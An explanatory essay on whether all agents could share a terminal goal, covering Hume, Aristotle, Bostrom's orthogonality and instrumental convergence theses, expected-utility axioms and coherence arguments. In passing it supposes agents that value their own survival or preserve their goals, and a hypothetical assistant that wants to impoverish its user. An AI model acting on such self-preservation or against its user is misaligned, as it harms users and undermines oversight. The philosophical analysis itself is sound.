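# What counts as a goal, and whether all agents could share a terminal one

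## What it would mean for every agent to share a terminal goal

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked whether everything people do serves a single terminal goal. Writers on artificial intelligence ask more broadly whether all sufficiently capable agents, human or not, would end up wanting the same thing. Their answers conflict, in good part because "goal", "terminal", "agent" and "every" each have several senses, and an answer that is true in one sense is often false in another.

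The ordinary way to find a terminal goal is to keep asking why a person wants something. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Exercise and health are instrumental goals here, and avoiding pain is a terminal one. Hume added that the man could also say he needs health for his work, which earns him money, which buys pleasure. So one instrumental goal can serve more than one terminal goal. Hume held that every such chain of reasons must stop, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, and that it stops at something people want because of how they feel about it, which reasoning cannot justify. His argument allows different people's chains to stop at different goals.

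### Four test systems

In the broadest sense, an agent is any system that acts on its surroundings and to which observers ascribe goals. This definition covers very different systems. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when it is warm enough. A mouse runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese, an example Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* to show how hard it is to say what goal even a simple creature has. A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only terminal goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2012) mentions it in *The Superintelligent Will*, alongside a machine that exists to count the grains of sand on Boracay. A person is the most familiar example and in some ways the least clear. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek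 doubt whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and point out that human values conflict and change over a lifetime.

Writers who tighten the definition of "agent" disagree about which of the four qualify. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, informally counts an agent as having goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A thermostat qualifies within its small range, since the room ends at twenty degrees whether it began at five or at fifteen. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires lasting effects on the environment, a memory that persists between interactions, and planning in several steps towards goals that adapt to circumstances instead of "fixed optimization targets". The thermostat fails this test, and on a strict reading so does the paperclip maximiser,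 because its target never changes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a graded scale, by Chiappetta and Mahari, on which a purely reactive system scores 0 for purpose and a system that holds its goals through distractions scores 3. A claim about every agent becomes easier to defend each time a definition excludes a difficult case.

### Five claims in one question

Suppose someone proposes G as the universal terminal goal, where G might be survival, happiness or power. The proposal could be any of these claims:

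- Every possible agent has G.
- Every rational agent has G.
- Most agents have G.
- Every agent that survives competition has G.
- Every agent ought to have G.

The claim about possible agents is the strongest of the four descriptive claims. It implies the claims about rational agents, most agents and survivors, and none of those implies it. One coherent description of an agent without G refutes it, even if no such agent ever exists. A survey of existing agents could not establish it. Kant made the corresponding point about pleasure in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he argued that even if all finite rational beings agreed about what pleases them, their agreement would be contingent.

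Whether all rational agents would share a terminal goal depends on what "rational" means. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be flawless at prediction, planning and choosing means. This would make him rational in a thin sense that concerns only means, though not in a thicker sense that also judges ends. Armstrong names Alan Gewirth as a defender of a universal claim in this area. Gewirth argued in 1978 that all agents must follow a principle requiring them to respect other agents' freedom and well-being, and A. Kornai has since used that argument as a starting point for work on the morality of machines. A defender of such a claim has to show that the argument binds agents who are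 rational in the thin sense, or admit that "rational" already includes the conclusion.

Whether most agents share G depends on which agents we count. The animals now alive, the machines engineers will build and all possible designs are different populations, and G could be common in one and rare in another. Bostrom defends a claim of roughly this kind, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain things, such as staying in existence, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. But this is convergence on means, and it does not imply that even most agents share a terminal goal.

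The claim about survivors is that agents without G may come into existence, but competition removes them, so if it holds, it holds only relative to a particular competition. The claim about what agents ought to want, by contrast, could be true even if no agent had G. For example, Kant thought the moral law binds every being with reason and will, and that beings with wants and physical motives experience it as a command because their wills can go against it. An agent that lacks G may be at fault, but it is not a counterexample to this kind of claim.

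### The order of "every" and "some"

Two sentences that sound alike differ enormously in strength. "Every agent has some terminal goal" allows each agent a goal of its own. "There is some terminal goal that every agent has" requires one goal for all of them. If T(a, g) means that agent a has terminal goal g, the sentences are:

∀a ∃g T(a, g)

∃g ∀a T(a, g)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The lower line implies the upper one, but the reverse inference is a fallacy that logicians call a quantifier shift. In *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, Green (2015) points out that although every father has a child, it does not follow that all fathers have the same child.

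Many readers have found this fallacy at the start of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The opening sentence moves from the observation that every art, inquiry, action and choice aims at some good to the statement that the good is "that at which all things aim". Green defends Aristotle by reading "the good" as goodness in general, which relates to particular goods as colour relates to red. Everything red or blue has a colour, but nobody concludes that everything has the same shade. This defence is plausible, but it means that all pursuits aim at the good only in the sense that each aims at something good.

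A harder passage comes in the next chapter. Aristotle supposes (A) that there is an end which we want for itself and for whose sake we want everything else, and (B) that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else. He concludes that this end is the best good. Critics including Elizabeth Anscombe and J. L. Ackrill took him to derive A from B, that is, to argue that because every chain of reasons stops somewhere there must be somewhere that all chains stop. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, follows Michael Wedin in treating A and B as two separate premises, and proves that together they yield something worth having. Let P(x, y) mean that people pursue x because of y. Then:

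(A) ∃x ∀y P(y, x)

(B) ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x → ¬P(x, y))

Let a be an end that satisfies A. People pursue every other end because of a, so no other end can satisfy B. Since some end does satisfy B, that end must be a. Now suppose that another end b also satisfied A. People would then pursue a because of b, so a would not satisfy B, which is a contradiction. There is therefore exactly one end for the sake of which people pursue every other end, and they don't pursue it for the sake of anything else.

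The inference is valid, but it doesn't help show that there is a universal goal, because premise A already asserts that there is one. Aristotle's argument for B also has a gap. He says that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity. Vranas objects that it could instead circle endlessly among just three things, with a pursued for b, b for c and c for a. Green answers that Aristotle counted such circles as infinite and meant B to exclude them. That may be right about Aristotle's intention, but it does not show that circles are impossible. A man might work to pay for his sailing and sail to be fit for work. Hume's argument has the same gap if it relies only on the impossibility of an endless series.

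Other readings of the passage weaken its conclusion. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* takes Aristotle to be describing a branching tree of activities with one highest end, and to leave open that other trees have their own. On any reading, the "everything" in the passage covers the things people do, not agents. Vranas can set aside whose choices are at issue for his purposes, but whether all agents share a goal depends on the answer. Even if each person did everything for the sake of a single end, that end could differ from one person to the next.

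### Shared form and shared content

Aristotle reports, in the translation on a University of Vermont page, that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness but that people disagree about what happiness is. Some say pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same man will say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Kant held that every finite rational being wishes to be happy, but that happiness is "only a general name" for whatever each one's feelings of pleasure and pain lead it to want. He compared the resulting agreement to a pledge by Francis I of France that he wished for the same thing as the Emperor Charles V, which was Milan.

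Two agents share the content of a goal when they want the same state of the world. They share only its form when one description fits both goals but the states differ. The test is whether some possible outcome would satisfy one agent and not the other. Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself, so any outcome that satisfied one frustrated the other. Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice and one piece of cheese shows the same contrast. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit when either finds the cheese, so they share content. In the competitive version, each needs to get there first, so they share only form.

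Ann and Ben are two agents who each want their own survival. If Ann dies and Ben lives, the outcome satisfies Ben's goal but not Ann's, so their goals differ in content, even though "wants its own survival" is true of both. Both may well survive, but that only makes their goals compatible. They would share a goal in content if both wanted Ann to survive, or if both wanted somebody to. If every agent wanted its own survival, one could still predict that each would avoid its own destruction, but not that any would help another.

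"Each agent wants its goals fulfilled" looks like an even safer candidate, but mainly because it has almost no content. On the natural reading, it means that the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips and the mouse wants cheese. The description fits every agent that has goals, even if those agents don't agree about anything.

On a more substantial reading, an agent wants fulfilment itself, whatever its goals are. Such an agent should gladly exchange its present goals for easier ones. The paperclip maximiser would refuse, because its later self would make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky gives a human example in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Gandhi would turn down a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that murders would follow, so on this reading the claim is false of him. Bostrom lists preserving one's present final goals among the instrumental goals that many agents share, but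 he allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it. Even agents of whom the claim was true would share only the form of a goal, because each would care about the fulfilment of its own goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to a universal terminal goal is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle accompany "more or less any final goal". By a final goal he means a terminal goal, and by intelligence something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

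Armstrong goes further and writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, for example because it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals.

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, some possible agent has making paperclips as its goal, since making paperclips is a tractable problem. According to the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, and its goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining aliens who pay humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip. People could work out how to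 make a great many, and they would still eat and do other useful things along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips without payment could use the same reasoning. Someone who rejects the strong form has to find a step that the paid agent can take and the unpaid one cannot. The obvious place to look is self-reflection, and Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be wrong if agents with some goals had special trouble keeping them.

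The weak form contradicts the claim that every possible agent has G, provided that an agent can have paperclips as its only terminal goal. Paperclips must be the only one because an agent that wanted both paperclips and G would fit the claim. Bostrom's examples meet this condition, since he describes machines with a "sole fundamental goal". The weak form also contradicts the claim that every rational agent has G if "rational" means good at choosing means to one's ends, but not if it has the thicker sense. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but replies that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

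The strong form also contradicts those two claims, as well as the view that agents can lack G but are less able as a result. It therefore removes one reason to expect that most agents, or all survivors, have G, but either could still be true. Most agents might have G because their makers like it, and one paperclip maximiser among a billion agents would not be evidence against that. All survivors might have G because the competition rewarded something other than ability.

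Neither form of the thesis contradicts the claim that every agent ought to have G, since the thesis describes which agents are possible and does not recommend any of them. Both forms do conflict with the combined view that every agent ought to have G and that anyone who understands what is right must be moved to do it. One can also reject the thesis by arguing that nothing counts as acting unless it already aims at G. Yudkowsky answers a similar argument about the word "intelligent" by remarking that defining it to exclude the paperclip maximiser would not change the machine's power. That is a good answer for someone worried about the machine, but it does not settle whether the machine is an agent.

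### What a definition of a goal has to supply

Nobody can check any of these claims without defining "goal". A usable definition has to specify who has the goal, what the goal is about, what makes it true that the agent has it, what makes it terminal, and when two goals are the same.

A goal is easy to attribute to the wrong entity. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, but the householder chose the temperature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it, so the goal here belongs to the householder. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek likewise distinguish the purposes of a machine's makers from the goals of the machine. They treat evolution the same way, since it shaped people as if for reproductive success, but people do not have that as their goal. A definition that ignored this distinction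 could make a goal look universal merely because one process had produced all the agents.

Even after we settle whose goal it is, we have to specify what the goal is. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of them, which leaves open how finely to describe those states. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could eat only later. Goals are easy to share when they are described coarsely. The mouse and a person both want food, but very few people want that particular piece of cheese. A goal may also concern the agent's own inputs instead of the world. If someone holds a match under the thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the device switches off, and a definition should let us tell whether it has then reached its goal.

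What makes it true that an agent has a goal might be its behaviour or some state inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random can look alike. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score for it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The empty maze only weakly supports so general a conclusion, because an experimenter can put the cheese back and watch the two mice behave differently. Psychologists already vary conditions in this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, the researchers take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit.

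It is harder to observe what makes a goal terminal, since a mouse cannot answer Hume's questions. Some goals are terminal only relative to the means that serve them. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek give the example of a student who wants good grades in order to get a job, which presumably serves some further goal. A goal can also be both an end and a means. Vranas, borrowing an example from C. D. C. Reeve, describes a cellist who plays both for the sake of playing and to contribute to a string quartet. Survival is the most difficult example. Bostrom observes that humans seem to value it partly for itself, whereas an artificial agent might value it only as a means to something else. An agent that valued survival for itself and one that valued it only as a means would behave alike until survival stopped being useful. For example, a paperclip maximiser would melt itself down if that gained it more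 paperclips, whereas an agent with survival as its terminal goal would not.

Finally, a definition of a goal must say when two goals are the same, or the word "share" has no fixed meaning. Abel and Ho distinguish the form in which an agent represents a goal from what the representation means, much as "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in grammar but have the same meaning. They suggest that the numbers in a formal goal get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, so two different sets of numbers can express one goal. For the formal goals they examine in most detail, these are preferences among ways of behaving. If the cheese lies on top of the only heater in the maze, a mouse that wants food and a mouse that wants warmth prefer the same routes. Judged by those preferences, the two mice surprisingly have the same goal in this maze, but different goals in any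 maze where the cheese and the heater are in different places.

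## Goals as utility functions

If two goals are the same whenever they express the same preferences, the simplest definition of a goal is the preferences themselves. Decision theorists use a definition of this kind. They start from how an agent compares outcomes, including gambles, and look for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that gambles the agent prefers have higher averages. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences have such a function.

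### Four axioms and a theorem

Write A ≼ B if the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B if it finds B strictly better, and A ∼ B if it is indifferent. Let pA + (1 − p)B stand for a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B can themselves be gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which appear in similar notation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), are these:

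- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in circles. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pC + (1 − p)A ∼ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, makes no difference to which is better. For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C.

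The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it would lose money. If it finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but A strictly better than C, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. Continuity looks false to people who think they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

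Independence has to hold in both directions. Suppose a mouse prefers any chance of cheese to none but does not care how large the chance is. Mixing never reverses its preferences, but it can erase them. The mouse prefers cheese to no cheese, yet it is indifferent between certain cheese and a coin toss for it, so no utility function fits its preferences.

For a finite set of outcomes, the theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, that makes this true of every pair of gambles:

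A ≼ B if and only if EU(A) ≤ EU(B)

EU(A), the expected utility of A, is the sum of the utilities of A's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The proof assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, we can then replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching simple gamble, which reduces the whole to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The agent prefers whichever gamble gives the larger chance of the best outcome.

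An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns holidays. A woman likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a gamble that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and we vary the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1,

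u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

If she satisfies the axioms, we can use this one measurement to predict choices she has not yet faced. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/8, so she will prefer a gamble with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. In general, u′ represents the same preferences as u exactly when u′ = au + b for some positive a and some b, which is a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, and it leaves the temperature itself unchanged. The numbers therefore don't measure how intensely anyone cares, because the same function fits a traveller who longs to visit Cardiff and one who only dislikes it less than the other two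 cities.

Utility functions carry information about risk, so this definition separates goals that ordinary descriptions treat as the same. Two paperclip maximisers, one with utility n for n paperclips and the other with utility √n, both always prefer more paperclips to fewer, but on this definition they have different goals because they can choose differently under risk. If each is offered either seven paperclips for certain or an even chance of sixteen or none, the first gambles, since its expected utility from the gamble is 8, which is more than 7. The second takes the seven, since √7 is about 2.6 and its expected utility from the gamble is 2.

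### No preference is universal

The theorem gives a short answer to whether all agents share a terminal goal, if an agent is anything whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Let u represent an agent's preferences ≼, and define reversed preferences ≼* so that A ≼* B exactly when B ≼ A. Then for any two gambles:

A ≼* B ⟺ B ≼ A ⟺ EU(B) ≤ EU(A) ⟺ −EU(A) ≤ −EU(B)

The expected utility calculated from −u is −EU, so −u represents the reversed preferences. By the theorem, those preferences satisfy all four axioms. If the original agent strictly prefers A to B, the reversed agent strictly prefers B to A. So no strict preference between two outcomes is common to all agents.

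An agent that is indifferent to everything would also be a counterexample, since a constant function satisfies the axioms. But such an agent arguably has no goals, and the statistician Leonard Savage's later version of the theory excludes it by requiring at least one strict preference. The reversed agent meets this requirement whenever the original does. For example, a paperclip minimiser is as consistent as a paperclip maximiser and has equally strong preferences about as many things.

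*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with everyday examples. Consistency stops a person from paying for taxi rides in a circle between cities, but it does not determine which city to prefer. Similarly, at least six orderings of pizza toppings are equally consistent.

The proof assumes that any preferences that fit the axioms could belong to some agent. It does not show that anyone could build the reversed agent, or that it would last long. A defender of a universal goal G therefore has to exclude some consistent preferences, and needs a reason other than that they lack G. The reason might be that some preferences are irrational even if they are consistent (Parfit thought this of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays), or it might come from how agents arise or what acting involves. Excluding the reversal of every remaining agent is not enough. For example,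 if three agents rank three outcomes A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, none is the reversal of another, but there is no pair of outcomes that all three rank the same way.

The argument also counts against the weaker claim that most agents share G, if we count each utility function and its negative equally. At most half of all agents can then have any given strict preference. Agents with utility functions drawn at random might still mostly choose the same means, however.

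Every agent in the class still maximises its own expected utility. The agents share only the form of this goal, since any change that raises expected utility for one agent lowers it for the agent with reversed preferences. Utility only summarises an agent's preferences and is not something the agent wants in addition to paperclips or holidays. Since u and u + 100 represent the same preferences, an agent gains nothing by moving from one to the other. Abel and Ho also interpret the rewards of machine learning as summaries of preferences.

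### When people break the axioms

It is doubtful whether a person counts as an agent on this definition. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. One ticket out of a hundred is about to be drawn, and people choose between these lotteries:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
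| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk a certain $2,400, and L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing either way. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If we set u($0) = 0 and subtract what the two lotteries in each pair have in common, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse inequality.

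One could conclude that these people are irrational or that the axioms are too strict, or one could describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L1 gets nothing and knows they could have had $2,400 for certain, whereas someone who draws it in L3 never had a guaranteed prize to choose. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", the preferences satisfy the axioms. This is probably the right description for many people. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, any violation can be explained away like this, and then the axioms no longer rule out any preferences.

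### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Taken to its limit, redescription makes each outcome a whole history, meaning everything that happens to a system and everything it does. Let π be any policy at all, that is, any rule that gives a system's action in each situation. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is one that π allows at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows π is certain to get 1, and no policy can do better. So whatever a system does, it maximises the expected value of some utility function. If π is random, the construction still works as long as we count every action with a nonzero probability under π as allowed.

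A rock that lies still maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it lies still. Because it has only one option, it also maximises every other utility function, including both u and −u for any u. The thermostat has two options, but the construction gives it the odd goal of switching on and off according to its rule. With a match under its sensor, it achieves this goal perfectly while the room stays cold.

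The negation proof also works for utility functions over histories, because it doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. But under this definition rocks have goals too, so it is of little use for working out what agents want.

### Does coherence lead to goals?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that knowing a system maximises expected utility does not tell us that it is goal-directed. Writers on AI safety have often inferred otherwise. They reason that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and can be exploited, so a very capable agent should have consistent preferences, maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals in the ordinary, worrying sense. The last step fails because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some function over histories, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches endlessly and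 an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

Shah has no formal definition of goal-directedness, but his companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, offers a test. Two programs play noughts and crosses identically. One works out its best move from the rules, and the other looks up each move in a table. If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the reasoning program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to almost anyone. Assigning a goal to the reasoning program lets us predict what it will do in new situations. We could also assign the table program the goal of following its table, but that would only list what it does.

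*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) develops a similar objection in detail in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that coherence does not logically exclude any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She adds that a creature can look coherent from outside without being coherent. An observer may be able to invent a utility function for the twitching creature, but if the creature has actual preferences and they conflict, it has a reason to change.

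Her main example is an imaginary digital assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really prefers its user to have money and a good membership, and merely weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and alter itself, it will probably do so, and then buy differently. Its makers have a similar incentive to correct it, and competitors that waste less may displace it.

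Grace uses the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that inner conflict is real even where behaviour does not reveal it. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave alike for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the quarrel.

Shah's argument is valid, and it defeats any attempt to derive goals from the axioms alone. Grace is also right that a hypothesis compatible with every observation can still make some observations more probable than others. But whether coherence does this for behaviour depends on which preferences we thought likely to begin with. If we consider every utility function over histories equally likely, and each choice leaves open the same number of histories, then no behaviour is more likely than any other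 and coherence exerts no force. Grace finds a force because she expects AI systems to start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. That is reasonable for systems that people build to be useful, but it already attributes fairly ordinary goals to them, and the evidence for it comes from facts about their makers.

Grace calls the step from coherence to goal-directedness a guess. She reasons that a creature that becomes more coherent usually stays close to where it started. If it will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire, and it will then waste less effort. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, since humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

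Even if Grace is right on every point, the pressure towards consistency does not push agents towards one goal. A twin of the digital assistant might want its user to be poor and unfit, and weigh these aims inconsistently. Becoming consistent would make the twin better at emptying the user's bank account. Competition might favour one assistant's goal over the other's, but consistency would not be the cause.

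### Restrictions that restore content

To exclude the trivial functions, one has to limit what counts as an outcome. Counting only the final state of the world, with no record of how it came about, would exclude them, but it would also rule out reasonable behavior. Someone who prefers having more money could not consistently pay to travel from one city to a second, then to a third and back to the first, because they would end up in the same place with less money. Yet as Grace points out, people pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home, and the airline isn't exploiting them, because they wanted the trip. A person may also want to keep a promise or hear a symphony through to the end, and no final state captures either.

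The proposal can also rule out too little. A sufficiently detailed snapshot of the world includes footprints, memories and receipts that could be used to reconstruct much of its history. This allows the trivial functions again, since U could assign 1 to states that contain the right traces. So the description of outcomes has to be coarse as well. It might record that someone visited Paris but not the order in which they moved their fingers.

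Coarse outcomes help only if we also exclude constant utility functions, which every behaviour maximises, and systems with only one option. Under all these restrictions, the thermostat has a goal and the rock, which has only one option, does not. The thermostat's outcomes are room temperatures, with those nearer twenty degrees ranked higher. If we open a window in winter, it turns on the heating and the room warms up again. The match under the sensor now makes the thermostat fail at its goal, which is the right result.

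Somebody must still decide which differences between outcomes are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of doing so. The first is to trade off fit against simplicity, preferring an account of the agent that explains a lot with few distinctions. Some measures of goal-directedness avoid the trivial fit in a related way. The second is to require the distinctions to be reasonable, so that an agent may not value a red ball more merely because it is Tuesday. This requirement would bring back the thicker sense of "rational", which judges ends as well as means. The encyclopedia also records a more relaxed view, on which expected utility theory only organises what we know about agents' beliefs and desires, and was never a test they could fail.

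None of these restrictions by itself produces a universal goal. They make it a real question whether a system prefers temperatures near twenty degrees, but a device wired to heat warm rooms and leave cold ones alone would have opposite preferences of the same kind.

### Means and ends in a complete outcome

Expected utility theory seems at first to contain the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. In Savage's version, the agent cares ultimately about outcomes, and the value of an act is the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, so acts are means to outcomes, which are the ends. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this structure with a person deciding whether to live on a boat. The possible outcomes include life on a boat with or without storm damage, and life as usual in the person's home town.

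Each of these outcomes has many features but only one number. We cannot tell from the number for life on an undamaged boat whether the person wants the sea, the solitude or the low rent, or whether the low rent matters only because it leaves money for something else. A terminal goal in the ordinary sense is usually a feature of outcomes, such as pleasure or survival, but the utility function does not list features.

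One can still look for terminal goals in a utility function by comparing outcomes that differ in only one respect. For a paperclip maximiser, an outcome might be described by whether the maximiser survives and the number of paperclips, n. If u(survives, n) = u(destroyed, n) for every n, the maximiser doesn't value survival for its own sake. If the two utilities differ for some n, it values survival apart from the paperclips that survival helps it make. This comparison works best with complete outcomes, which include everything survival leads to, because a difference in utility then can't come from survival's usefulness.

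The comparison has limits. Features can matter in combination, as for a cellist who enjoys playing only when she is in a quartet, and then no feature contributes a separate amount. Some comparisons also require outcomes that may be impossible, such as a person feeling pleasure with no brain activity. And two people can have the same utility function for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory cannot describe reasons. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a more general theory in which preferences depend on the properties an agent notices in each option.

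The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory does not require ultimate outcomes. The agent has preferences over propositions, such as "I live on a boat". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Each of those ways divides into still more specific ones, if only by how some coin would land, so there is no bottom level. Jeffrey's agent therefore has well-defined preferences even though its reasons need not stop, as Hume thought they must, at something wanted for its own sake. An agent can thus be consistent and yet have no terminal goal identifiable within the theory.

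### Incomplete preferences

The completeness axiom is the least plausible as a description of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone who cannot rank these worlds need not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding a third new reader should make them prefer the first world, but often it doesn't.

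Whether such gaps exist depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, which makes preferences automatically complete, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and a person may have no judgement about how two options compare. *Rational preference* (1996) points out that "utility" and "preference" have no single uncontroversial meaning.

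Theorists often represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent strictly prefers B to A only if B's expected utility is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. When the functions rank A and B in opposite orders, the agent has no preference between them, and theorists dispute what it should do. The philosopher Isaac Levi would permit any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one function. A more cautious rule is to pick the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions is highest. Two agents with the same set of functions could follow different rules and act differently, so the set may not include everything we would want to call the agent's goal.

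Capable agents may be able to avoid exploitation without filling in the gaps in their preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximise expected utility. Suppose a charity worker swaps funding to teach three people to read for funding to help two people reach sixty, then swaps that for funding to teach two people to read. She had no preference against either swap, but she ends up with less than she started with. She could prevent this by refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than an option she had earlier given up. She would not need to decide how many people learning to read is worth as much as helping two people reach sixty.

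Incomplete preferences make a universal goal harder to defend. If we replace every utility function in an agent's set with its negative, all the agent's strict preferences reverse, so the earlier proof still applies. An agent's set can also contain both u and −u. These functions rank any two options that u distinguishes in opposite orders, so the agent strictly prefers neither option.

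## Goals as reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. It assigns a number, called a reward, to each step an agent takes, whereas expected utility theory assigns a number to each complete outcome. On this definition, an agent's goal is to get as much total reward as it can.

### Rewards, returns and values

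Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current step and not on how the agent got there. For a mouse in a maze, the states could be the places where it can stand, the actions the directions in which it can run, and the reward 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for any other step. If the mouse receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted return is

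r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

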